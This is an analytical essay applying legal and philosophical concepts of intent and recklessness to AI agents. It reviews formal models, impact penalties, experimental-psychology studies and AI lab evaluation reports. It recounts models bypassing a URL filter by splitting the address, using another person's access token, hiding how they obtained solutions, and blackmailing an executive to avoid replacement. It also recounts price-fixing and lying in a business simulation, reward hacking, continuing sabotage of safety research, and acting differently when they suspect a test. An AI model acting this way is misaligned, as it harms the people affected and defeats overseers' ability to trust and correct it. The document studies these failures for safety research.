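In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point, increasing one requires decreasing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a fixed objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the value of that objective for as long as it can.

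Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. This would improve the robot's score, so the process would not have settled.

An omitted attribute can reach its minimum without disaster if that minimum is tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the person's overall utility falls below any given level. The first is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Given some technical conditions, diminishing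 returns are enough to ensure this, because the thousandth unit of a good is then worth less than what the robot gives up to get it. The boundedness condition is also necessary, because without it a robot can pursue some incomplete objective to the limit without driving utility down in this way.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a recommender system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because revenue is easy to measure while well-being is extremely hard to measure. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens if they reward any other pair of attributes.

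This formalizes indifference, since the robot gives the omitted attributes no weight and the result holds whatever it believes about them. The damage is less clearly a side effect, because the robot lowers an omitted attribute in order to free resources and would act differently if that attribute were held fixed. By the blocking test, the robot intends to take the resources. Whether it also intends the loss of well-being depends on whether the model separates the two, as with the man on the looped track. Yudkowsky's AI that uses people for their atoms raises the same difficulty.

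The assumptions are strong, since they require that the objective never changes, the robot never stops, and everything people value competes with everything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing them improves the outcome. If the robot must keep the omitted attributes exactly as it found them, any gain on its objective is also a gain for the person. She can also guarantee improvement if she can update the objective often enough and the robot changes the world slowly and without waste. This guarantee lasts until she cares equally about more attributes than one objective can cover.

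In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend the argument to objectives that may refer to everything but describe it imperfectly. They consider any fixed objective that scores outcomes and ignores how the agent reached them. They define catastrophe by comparison with two robots. The first is untrained and acts at random, so it will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and perfectly optimises a random objective, so it would rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic if it is well below the first robot's and part of the way down to the second's.

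Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The agent in their model knows its environment exactly, so its actions do not result from mistaken beliefs that could be corrected. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

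### Penalties for side effects

Keeping the omitted attributes fixed works only if someone knows what they are. Researchers have therefore looked for a general measure of impact that they could subtract from an agent's reward without listing everything that matters. In an early proposal, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) suggested a large penalty for making the world different from how it would have been if the AI had never existed.

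Later measures were based on what the agent could still do after acting. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the two best known. Relative reachability, from 2019, penalises actions that leave the agent less able to reach desirable states, which encourages reversible actions. It would penalise deleting a file that has no backup, but not moving the file to another folder. Attainable utility preservation, from 2020, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any action that substantially changes how well it could pursue them. The reasoning is that an action with large effects on many arbitrary goals probably also has a large effect on the things people care about. A gain in ability counts as a change, so the penalty also discourages the agent from acquiring power it does not need.

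In the two-route example, a penalty works like an artificial L. The indifferent agent switches to Route B once the penalty for destroying other people's work is above about 3.3, though it still has no concern for those people. A penalty is a poor remedy for negligence. The negligent agent already gives the loss a weight of 20, but because it believes the risk is 1%, it would switch only if the penalty added more than 80. The purposeful agent switches at the same point as the indifferent one, but it still needs the space, so it has a reason to look for a way to clear the server that the penalty doesn't cover.

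Choosing the size of the penalty is a persistent problem, because a penalty that is too small doesn't change the agent's behavior and one that is too large stops it from doing anything useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the fixed size with one that adjusts while the agent runs, and gives formal guarantees on how often the agent will break its limits. It also allows measures of impact other than the ability to earn auxiliary rewards.

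*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a trial in which language-model agents do favours for one another, some of which damage the work of an absent team. Penalising harmful favours reduced the rate of harm among these "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the improvement in safety came from agents being less helpful. Automatic feedback about errors that earlier edits had caused seemed to help agents choose safer ways to carry out favours while continuing to grant them. In the two-route example, a penalty raises L and feedback corrects the estimate of the risk. If feedback alone makes agents safer, some of the harm probably occurred because they failed to notice it.

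### Removing the incentive but not the effect

A penalty discourages an effect whatever the agent's reason for causing it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose instead to remove the agent's reason for causing the effect. They call parts of the world "delicate" if, like a person's political views, they are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. They train the agent only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. To do this, the designer calculates the reward as if that part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour.

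Their simplest test is a small simulated world in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as though the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path. The objective removes its reason to push the person in but doesn't give it a reason to avoid doing so by accident.

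A second experiment shows that a system can still cause an effect after its incentive to do so is removed. The experiment simulates a recommendation system whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only where the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare such a part to a puzzle box that comes apart easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

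Suppose a designer applied the method to the two-route example and treated other people's work as delicate. The purposeful agent would calculate its reward as though their jobs were still in the way, value Route A at 7, and take Route B. The indifferent agent would not change its behavior, because it gained nothing from the harm. The reckless and negligent agents would stop giving weight to the loss and become indifferent. The careful agent, which took Route B because it valued Route A at 4, would now value Route A at 10 and take it. Other people's work on a shared server is not stable, since an agent with no interest in it can still destroy it by accident.

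## How people judge the mental states of humans and machines

Formal definitions of intent give clear answers when someone knows what an agent believes and values. Jurors rarely know this about a defendant, so they have to infer his state of mind from what he did and what he had reason to notice, and then decide which legal level of culpability it fits. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested how ordinary people make these judgements, mostly with short stories about fictional characters.

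### The chairman who did not care

The best-known of these stories is about a company chairman. *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) presented it to 78 people in a Manhattan park, each of whom read one of two versions. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. In the other version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about helping it.

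Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar result with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who sends a squad to the top of a hill. The lieutenant cares only about taking the hill. In one version he knows his order will put soldiers in the line of fire, and in the other he knows it will take them out of it. In the first version, 77% said he had intentionally put the soldiers in danger, and in the second, 30% said he had intentionally taken them out of it. Many later studies have found the same asymmetry, which philosophers call the Knobe effect.

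In both versions, the chairman combines knowledge with indifference, since he expects the side effect and gives it no weight. He would start the programme even if it did not affect the environment, so he has no intent in either version under a test that fixes the outcome in advance. But Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, which is not quite the same as asking whether he aimed to. Knobe notes that Bratman's theory allows that people sometimes bring about a side effect intentionally. Someone could agree with Bratman that Strategic Bomber does not intend the children's deaths and still say that he kills them intentionally.

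Knobe suggests that people call bad side effects intentional because they are readier to blame than to praise. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave the chairman and the lieutenant an average of 4.8 for blame when the side effect was bad, but only 1.4 for praise when it was good. Participants who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the side effect intentional, though this correlation doesn't show which judgement came first. If blame came first, that would be a problem for criminal trials, where jurors should decide the defendant's state of mind before deciding guilt, and base guilt on it.

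*The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, divides the rival explanations by whether they appeal to people's concept of intentional action. Adams and Steadman accepted Knobe's finding about ordinary language, as he acknowledged in a reply, but questioned what it shows. Someone who blames the chairman might say "intentionally" because "unintentionally" would sound like an excuse. Machery (2008) objected in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* that Knobe had no principled way to separate what people understand by a concept from what merely affects their use of it on a given occasion.

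Holton (2011), in *Norms and the Knobe effect*, uses norms to explain the asymmetry instead. On an account of this kind, a person who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but a person follows a norm intentionally only if it guides what he does. No norm about the environment guides the chairman, so he can harm the environment intentionally but not help it intentionally. This explanation does not assume that people are biased or confused. If it is right, the ordinary meaning of "intentionally", for harmful side effects, is close to the legal category of knowledge.

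However, some people call a harm intentional well below that level. *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2012 study by Pam Mueller, Lawrence Solan and John Darley, in which a worker suffers an electric shock during an emergency repair. Participants tended to treat the injury as intentional whether the employer had known it would happen or had only been reckless. Even when he put the chance of injury at only 3%, 35% of participants said he had acted intentionally. For participants to call the injury intentional, the employer had to know how it would happen, but not which worker would be hurt. This pattern suggests that a company running a risky AI agent on a thousand servers could expect little sympathy for not knowing whose work the agent would destroy.

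### Whether jurors can tell the levels apart

A juror applying the Model Penal Code has to distinguish four levels of culpable mental state, not just decide whether a harm was intentional. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) used 150 three-sentence stories about a man called John to test whether people can make these distinctions. In one set, John drops some wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. Only the middle sentence, which describes his state of mind, changes between versions. In the reckless version, John is aware of a substantial risk that cyclists will hit the planks, but he leaves them there because he wants to get on with his carpentry.

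Altogether, 1,326 American adults took part. In the sorting experiment, 201 of them each read thirty stories about John and matched his state of mind to one of five definitions, which stayed on the screen. They were good at recognising purpose and blamelessness but poor at recognising the states in between. They mistook recklessness for knowledge slightly more often than they identified it correctly. Nine professors of criminal law, who sorted the same stories as a check, were right 84% of the time.

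Other participants rated how much John deserved punishment, from 0 to 9. Their ratings differed significantly between the knowing and reckless versions in only six of the thirty sets, and in one of those six, the reckless John was rated as deserving more punishment. Neither reading the legal definitions nor practicing sorting produced a clear difference. Even participants who sorted at least three-quarters of the stories correctly did not give significantly different ratings to the two levels.

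The wording of the stories may have led readers to punish the reckless John for callousness. Several of the reckless stories said that he chose to ignore the risk, and some said that he "simply doesn't care" about it, while the knowing stories had no such language. In their 2014 follow-up with 1,613 people, Ginther and colleagues first simplified the definitions, then removed this language from the reckless stories and lowered some of the stated risks. After they changed "very likely" to "some risk" in one of the phrases, the rate of correct sorting rose from 42% to 70%. But the gap in punishment between knowing and reckless acts did not grow.

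| John's state of mind | Correct in Shen and colleagues | Most common mistake there | Correct with simpler definitions, in Ginther and colleagues | Average punishment with those definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 78% | Knowledge (14%) | 81% | 5.7 |
| Knowledge | 50% | Recklessness (30%) | 53% | 4.9 |
| Recklessness | 40% | Knowledge (42%) | 47% | 4.8 |
| Negligence | 48% | Recklessness (31%) | 63% | 3.4 |
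| Blameless | 88% | Negligence (8%) | 78% | 1.4 |

People can learn to distinguish knowledge from recklessness, but they don't seem to think the difference matters much to what a person deserves. Alexander's theory, which traces both to a single fault, fits this better than the Code does. Yet the difference can greatly affect a person's sentence. Shen and colleagues report that in Colorado a knowing killing could carry a mandatory 16 to 48 years in prison, while a reckless one carried two to six years and could end in probation.

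These experiments differ greatly from a trial. Jurors hear one case, argued by two sides, and decide it together, whereas the participants read dozens of stories alone at a computer. The stories also stated what John was thinking. Shen and colleagues point out that no witness ever testifies that a defendant was "consciously aware of a substantial risk", and that real jurors have to infer this from the act and its circumstances.

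Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoding Guilty Minds*, therefore gave people only facts from which to infer what John knew. With little or no training, participants sorted his states of mind largely as the Code assumes. The stories, however, were about existing circumstances, such as whether a suitcase contained drugs, not about results. It is probably easier to judge whether a man knew what was in his suitcase than how likely he thought an accident was. Participants also tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment where the law usually requires knowledge. For instance, a man who transports hazardous waste without a permit is generally guilty only if he knows that the waste is hazardous. Many participants would presumably convict him if he knowingly took the risk that it was.

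None of this research tests belief and concern separately. The chairman is both certain of the damage and indifferent to it, and the original reckless John was sometimes both aware of a risk and indifferent to it. To find out how much indifference matters to jurors, an experimenter would also need a chairman who is equally certain of the damage but regrets it and goes ahead anyway.

### Knowledge and recklessness in the brain

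People might struggle to separate knowledge from recklessness because there is no real difference between them in the mind. Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, looked for a difference by scanning the brains of 40 people while they decided whether to smuggle something. On each trial, participants saw between one and five suitcases, one of which had valuable contents, and chose whether to carry a random one through a checkpoint. They also saw how likely the guards were to search them. Participants who saw one suitcase knew they would be carrying the valuable contents, while those who saw five knew only that there was a 20% chance they would be.

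Half of the 40 participants learned the chance of a search before they saw the suitcases. For this half, a statistical model used brain activity to predict with 71% accuracy whether they were looking at one suitcase or five. Its accuracy was somewhat higher when distinguishing one suitcase from three or four. With two suitcases, which meant a 50% risk, accuracy fell to 55%, not significantly better than chance. For the other half, who saw the suitcases first, the model did no better than chance at any level of risk.

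The result at 50% suggests that knowledge and recklessness may lie on a continuum in the brain, which would help explain why jurors confuse them. The failure with the second group is harder to interpret. Both groups saw the same pictures, so the failure is evidence that the model was not merely detecting how many suitcases were on the screen. But a person who sees a single suitcase knows what is in it, whether or not they have learned the chance of a search. Vilares and colleagues suggest that participants may have waited for all the information before working out the risks. If so, the scans might reflect how people made the decision as much as the belief behind it.

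The smuggling was also hypothetical, and the instructions avoided the word "contraband" to avoid putting off people who dislike breaking the law. Even a perfect version of the test would measure only whether a smuggler was certain or uncertain, not whether he cared about the people his cargo might hurt. Courts will also not have a scan from the moment of the crime.

### Robots, companies and blame

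Many people are willing to blame a robot, though many philosophers think this makes no sense. In several experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues, roughly 60–70% of participants were comfortable blaming an artificial agent for breaking a moral norm. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) suspected that people blame AI systems because they think such systems can have guilty states of mind.

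*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested this idea on 513 Americans with a story about a potato farm. Jarvis, who manages the fields, uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot that can make its own decisions. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or does not. The season then turns out dry and many people in the area fall seriously ill, or it turns out rainy and nobody is harmed.

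Participants judged the action about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered most in all three cases. The company received almost the same blame as the person. The robot generally received somewhat less, though participants thought it had about as much knowledge and desire as the others. Few thought that any version of Jarvis wanted to pollute the water, and average agreement stayed below the middle of the scale even when Jarvis knew what the fertiliser would do.

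Stuart and Kneer also checked whether people meant "knew" literally. They offered participants more cautious wordings, such as that the robot "had information" about the pollution, and found no sign that people preferred these more for the robot than for the employee. Stuart and Kneer take this to mean that people literally ascribe knowledge to robots. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because participants in the relevant versions had just read the sentence "Jarvis knows this", so they were partly repeating the story when they agreed that the robot knew. An investigator with only a log of commands would not have a statement of what the robot knew.

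When people attribute mental states to a robot, their judgments are evidence about people. Stuart and Kneer mention research by Banks in which participants ascribed mental states equally to robots and humans that behaved alike, yet about 60% said no when asked directly whether a particular robot had a mind. People's answers depend on which question they are asked, even when nothing inside the robot changes.

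Stuart and Kneer were surprised to find that, when the robot knew about the pollution, participants blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did. They suggest that once there are victims, people want a human being to answer for the damage, so they hold back from blaming the machine. This is plausible, but the direct comparison only just reached statistical significance and used a single story. In earlier research by Hong on car accidents, by contrast, participants blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accident, and the gap grew with the amount of harm.

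Stuart and Kneer cite earlier evidence that the more people blame an AI system, the less they blame its owners, users and designers. They also report that people attribute more mental states and more blame to AI systems that seem more sophisticated. A company whose AI agent has done serious damage may therefore benefit from telling a jury how intelligent and independent the agent is, even though the jury cannot convict the agent.

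## Controlled tests of harmful side effects in AI models

Stuart and Kneer could tell their participants what the robot on the potato farm knew about the fertiliser, but researchers who test a real AI model have to find out what it knows. They put the model in a situation where the quickest way to finish a task would damage something, then count how often it does the damage. To find out why, they alter the situation or look inside the model. Anthropic has published detailed results of this kind, though it was testing its own products.

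### What laboratories mean by "reckless"

The loose definition under which ending everyone's jobs on the shared server was reckless comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April. It is based on the safety constraint that a model ignores, so a model that opens a forbidden web page is reckless even if nobody could come to harm. In law, recklessness depends on the risk instead. A driver can obey every traffic rule and still be reckless if he knows he is taking a substantial and unjustified risk with someone's life.

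Anthropic's wording had changed by September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which concerns four tests in which the company's models gained access to the systems of real organisations, describes recklessness as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". This is closer to the law than the April definition because willingness is a state of mind. But it describes the model's concern about harm and leaves out whether the model thought the harm certain, likely or remote. The phrase therefore covers knowledge, recklessness and indifference, and even purpose when the harm is a means of finishing the task.

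Anthropic found a second fault in the same incidents, which it calls "biased reasoning". The models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet and not in a simulation. A lawyer would call a model negligent at most if it honestly misread the evidence, but wilfully blind if it thought the systems were very probably real and deliberately avoided finding out.

A company deciding whether to release a model has good reason to count how often the model ignores constraints. But this count cannot show that the model was reckless in the legal sense, because that requires evidence of what the model noticed.

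### How often models do damage when tempted

For the April card, Anthropic built a test to provoke destructive behaviour. The model is partway through a task that is difficult to finish without side effects. It has little time and cannot ask a person for guidance, but it could solve the problem by taking an unauthorised action. A second AI model simulates the response to each command, so no real systems are at risk. Anthropic counts a run as destructive if, for example, the model disrupts other users or services, and as ineffective if it gives up without properly looking for a safe alternative.

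Claude Mythos Preview was destructive 0.3% of the time and ineffective another 0.5%, a large improvement on earlier models. The ineffectiveness rate matters because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing to do anything.

Another test in the April card starts from real mistakes. Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which a model had deleted files, killed jobs or forced through changes without permission. It cut each session off just before the damage and had Mythos Preview and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, choose the next action. Mythos Preview chose destructive actions less often, though the size of the difference depended heavily on whose sessions the researchers used. Both models did the damage less than half the time, which Anthropic takes as a sign that destructive behaviour is abnormal. It also means that one logged accident is weak evidence of how a model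 tends to act, because the same model in the same position might well have done something else.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes a more elaborate version of this test. Each model could take up to eight actions in a simulation that gave it the files from the original session. Models are more likely to repeat mistakes from their own sessions, so the researchers used sessions from several models and averaged the results. Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do damage, and more likely than Claude Opus 4.8. Its damage also tended to spread further, for instance to shared databases, and it bypassed safety guardrails more often. Even so, Anthropic flagged only 1–2% of sessions for this behaviour.

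Another AI model judged this test and saw only the tested model's commands. Anthropic had removed the tested model's reasoning and comments, so the scores reflect only its conduct. Models that issued the same commands would get the same score whether they acted on purpose, carelessly or with indifference.

Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 computer tasks it had made impossible, such as forwarding an email that does not exist. An overeager model might write the missing email itself and send it. Mythos 5 did this sort of thing slightly more often than Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8, but less often when its instructions discouraged it. The instructions evidently influenced its choices, even if the possibility of misleading the recipient did not.

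Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. In November, Anthropic announced an upgraded model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed that model's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment remained low.

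### Signs that the model knows

The June card states that Mythos 5 is aware, while taking reckless and destructive actions, that they are transgressive. Most of the evidence comes from the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

Researchers have several ways to read activations. A probe detects a particular concept, such as dishonesty, and researchers can build one by comparing activations on contrasting examples. A sparse autoencoder separates activations into many features, which researchers label from the passages where each is most active. An activation verbaliser is a model trained to translate activations into short descriptions in ordinary language.

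For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript for most of the later stage of training. An AI system sorted the transcripts with the strongest signals, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. Anthropic then gave an AI investigator a verbaliser and told it to look for places where the activations did not match the model's stated reasoning.

In one behavioural test case, Mythos 5 needed figures from a public web page, but its instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter rejected its first attempt. The model wrote that it would just see whether the network was reachable. Its next command split the web address into fragments and rejoined them so that the filter would not recognise the address. The verbaliser described the fragments as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter".

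Sometimes a model's written reasoning is enough to show that it recognized a problem before acting. In another test, Mythos 5 had to submit a code change but found that the company had blocked the usual tool for security reasons. It came across another employee's access token and noted that the change would appear under that person's name. It wrote that this was "ethically questionable" and then used the token.

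These cases are good evidence that the model can register a rule while breaking it. In the *Model Penal Code*, however, "conscious disregard" refers to disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk of harm, not a rule. Mythos 5 could represent its web address trick as forbidden without estimating whether it would harm anyone. The borrowed token case comes closer to the legal test because the model had identified the person affected and what would happen to her.

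A verbaliser's description is also weaker evidence than a confession. Anthropic warns that verbalisers can hallucinate. Even an accurate description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, and the model may not be reasoning about that concept or acting on it. Features for deception can activate when a model merely reads about deception, and Anthropic had to filter out such cases when it studied Mythos Preview.

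How Anthropic selected the transcripts further limits the finding. The investigator searched for mismatches in transcripts that already looked suspicious, so the results show that this awareness occurs but not how often. The card's opening summary makes the claim in general terms, but the wording in its list of key findings, that the evidence indicates awareness "in some cases", is safer.

The same tools can also provide evidence that a model broke a rule by accident, which makes them more credible. An early version of Mythos Preview had been told not to read certain database records that held the answer to its task, but it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, and Anthropic concluded that this part was an accident. Features for cheating became active only after the model had seen the answer, which it then used without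 saying so.

In another transcript, a safety filter blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model planned a way round the filter. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the verbaliser described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model registered that it was getting round a check but did not regard this as wrong. A court would usually treat a defendant in that position as aware of the facts, even though he believed he was entitled to go ahead.

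### Whether noticing the risk stops the model

Researchers use steering to test whether a model's activations affect its behaviour, which reading the activations does not show. They add a chosen pattern to the activations and watch what the model does. Anthropic cut off coding sessions just before a destructive action and steered an earlier version of Mythos Preview in them.

The model was less likely to do damage when it wrote out some reasoning before acting, apparently because this made the risks more salient. Patterns associated with being cautious, analytical or a perfectionist led to more reasoning and less damage. More surprisingly, patterns for frustration and paranoia had the same effect, while patterns for feeling peaceful or relaxed had the opposite effect. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it reason first.

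These results are hard to reconcile with complete indifference. In the two-route example, thinking longer about the risk would not change the indifferent agent's choice, but the negligent agent switches routes once someone corrects its estimate. In sessions where a little thought prevented the damage, Mythos Preview behaved more like the negligent agent. It had some concern for the files or jobs in its way but had not noticed the danger, or had acted before it could affect its choice. A less flattering possibility is that thinking reminded the model of what its developers would disapprove of.

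In a second steering experiment, Anthropic took a transcript in which the model had searched for credentials it was not supposed to have, and adjusted a feature associated with unsafe and risky code. With the feature turned down, the model tried ordinary methods and never considered searching for the credentials. With it turned up, the model often stopped, said that the task was unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, turning such a feature up moderately made the misbehaviour more common, and only stronger amplification suppressed it.

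Anthropic thinks these features represent both the forbidden action and a negative attitude towards it. A weak signal can suggest the action, and a strong one can trigger a refusal. This resembles the behaviour of the reckless agent in the two-route example, which gives the harm some weight and would stop if the risk seemed high enough. The resemblance is loose, because amplifying a feature probably changes much more than an estimate of risk.

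Anthropic also compared the finished model with an earlier version that had only been trained to predict text. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness had increased the most, while destructive actions and concealment had declined modestly. Later training therefore seems to have made the model more eager to finish its tasks but not more inclined to destroy things, as one would expect if the damage is a side effect.

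### Tests in which harm is the means

Other experiments give a model a reason to hurt someone. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model manages a company's email and learns that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. The model can argue against being replaced, threaten to expose the affair, or do nothing.

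In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models often acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical and chose it anyway as the most effective option. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die.

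The models in these runs used the threat as a means to their goal, so the legal level of intent is purpose. Lynch and colleagues tested this much as Ward and colleagues' definition of intent would require. When they removed both the planned replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, no model blackmailed anyone, so the executive's distress was not a goal in itself. The scenarios left the model few other ways to achieve its goal, so the percentages describe behaviour under contrived pressure and give little evidence of how often a deployed model would blackmail someone.

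Later tests have put models under pressure in less dramatic settings. For the June card, the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, run a simulated vending machine business. Fable 5 was told that after a year all but the most profitable agent would be shut down. It planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could control the competitor's prices. It also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. When it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices.

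Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it under the name of "market stabilization". Andon Labs had not seen another model justify its misbehaviour so readily while explicitly aware that it was wrong. However, the model would not commit insurance fraud, even under pressure.

The model also reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers were part of the simulation. If it believed that no real person would lose money, it was not aware of a risk to anyone, even if it clearly saw that the conduct would be wrong in a real market. The test is therefore better evidence about the model's respect for rules than about its concern for people.

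### Failures that follow no steady aim

So far, every explanation has assumed that a model has fairly stable goals and weights. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested that assumption by giving models the same task many times and comparing the mistakes. If a model makes the same mistake every time, its error is bias. If its answers scatter, the error is variance. They define incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

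incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Incoherence is near 0 for a model that reliably pursues the wrong goal and near 1 for one that fails in a different way each time. Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, in all the tasks and leading models they measured. Larger models were not consistently more coherent, and in several settings they were less coherent. They expect AI systems to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, and to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

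Anthropic's tests with interrupted coding sessions fit this account, because a model that had destroyed something usually acted differently when it faced the same choice again. If the damage was partly due to chance, it may be a mistake to look for the state of mind behind a single run.

But a model that behaves incoherently may still be indifferent to harm. An agent that gives other people's files no weight, and finds two routes about equally good for its task, may take either one, so its choices will look random and some will be harmful. An agent that cared about the files would take the safe route nearly every time. Variation between runs is therefore strong evidence against a settled wish to do harm, but much weaker evidence that the model cares about avoiding it.

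### Working for the grader

Another possibility is that a model has a stable aim that nobody intended, which is to score well. Developers train models by rewarding outputs approved by a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

In one coding task that Anthropic describes, the project's history already contained the finished solution, and the instructions did not forbid Mythos 5 from looking at it. The model used the solution. In its written reasoning, it noted that the task was graded and described using the solution as ordinary engineering. Its final report to the user presented a clean result and did not mention where the solution had come from.

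Anthropic found that Mythos 5 occasionally reasons about whether it is being graded, or about how to satisfy a grader in ways its user would not want, and that this became more common during training. The model almost never states this reasoning openly, and the evidence comes mostly from its activations. The reasoning appeared disproportionately in training tasks whose graders were easy to exploit, and less often in ordinary use. When Anthropic suppressed it by steering, the model's style of communication changed, but Anthropic saw no significant effect on more serious behaviour. For instance, the reasoning seems to make the model emphasise how carefully it is following instructions.

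A model that works for its grader would treat harm to other people as a side effect, and would weigh that harm by whether it thought the grader would notice. On a test that checked for deleted files, it would look careful, and its apparent concern for the files would affect its choices. That concern would disappear on a task where nobody checked, and the model could then behave exactly like the indifferent agent.

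### When the model recognises the test

Every result so far depends on the model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere, and Lynch and colleagues found evidence that it may not. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being tested.

Models can also suspect that they are being tested without saying so. In the April card, Anthropic reported signs of such awareness in 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns during a behavioural audit, and in most of these the model did not mention it. Anthropic found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns of ordinary internal use. For the June card, it steered Mythos 5 to reduce its awareness of being tested and saw no dramatic change in behaviour, which is somewhat reassuring. However, Anthropic's measures of awareness gave inconsistent results,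 and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluation may be more widespread than the company believes.

The UK government's AI Security Institute examined the problem in its own tests for the June card. It asked models to tell real sessions from artificial copies, and it tested whether they would sabotage AI safety research. Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research unprompted, but it sometimes continued the sabotage when the institute gave it the opening of a session in which it had already begun.

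| | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked out the real session | 84% | 72% | 78% | 60% |
| Carried on sabotage already under way | 14% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Reasoning did not match output, among measured cases of continued sabotage | 69% | 68% | 0% | 15% |

The bottom row probably rests on few cases for the older models, since they rarely continued. In most of Mythos 5's cases, its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, did not match what it went on to do. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to establish the model's state of mind by reading that reasoning. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a similar case from training, in which Mythos Preview's internal reasoning about how to avoid detection by a grader did not appear in its written reasoning.

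Recent models also say more often that they suspect they are being tested. In Anthropic's behavioural audit for the June card, Mythos 5 speculated about this roughly as often as Opus 4.8 and more often than Mythos Preview. This makes good results harder to interpret, because a model may have learned to respect limits only when it thinks someone is watching. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledged that, for this reason, it could not be confident that good performance in its tests reflected behaviour in real use.

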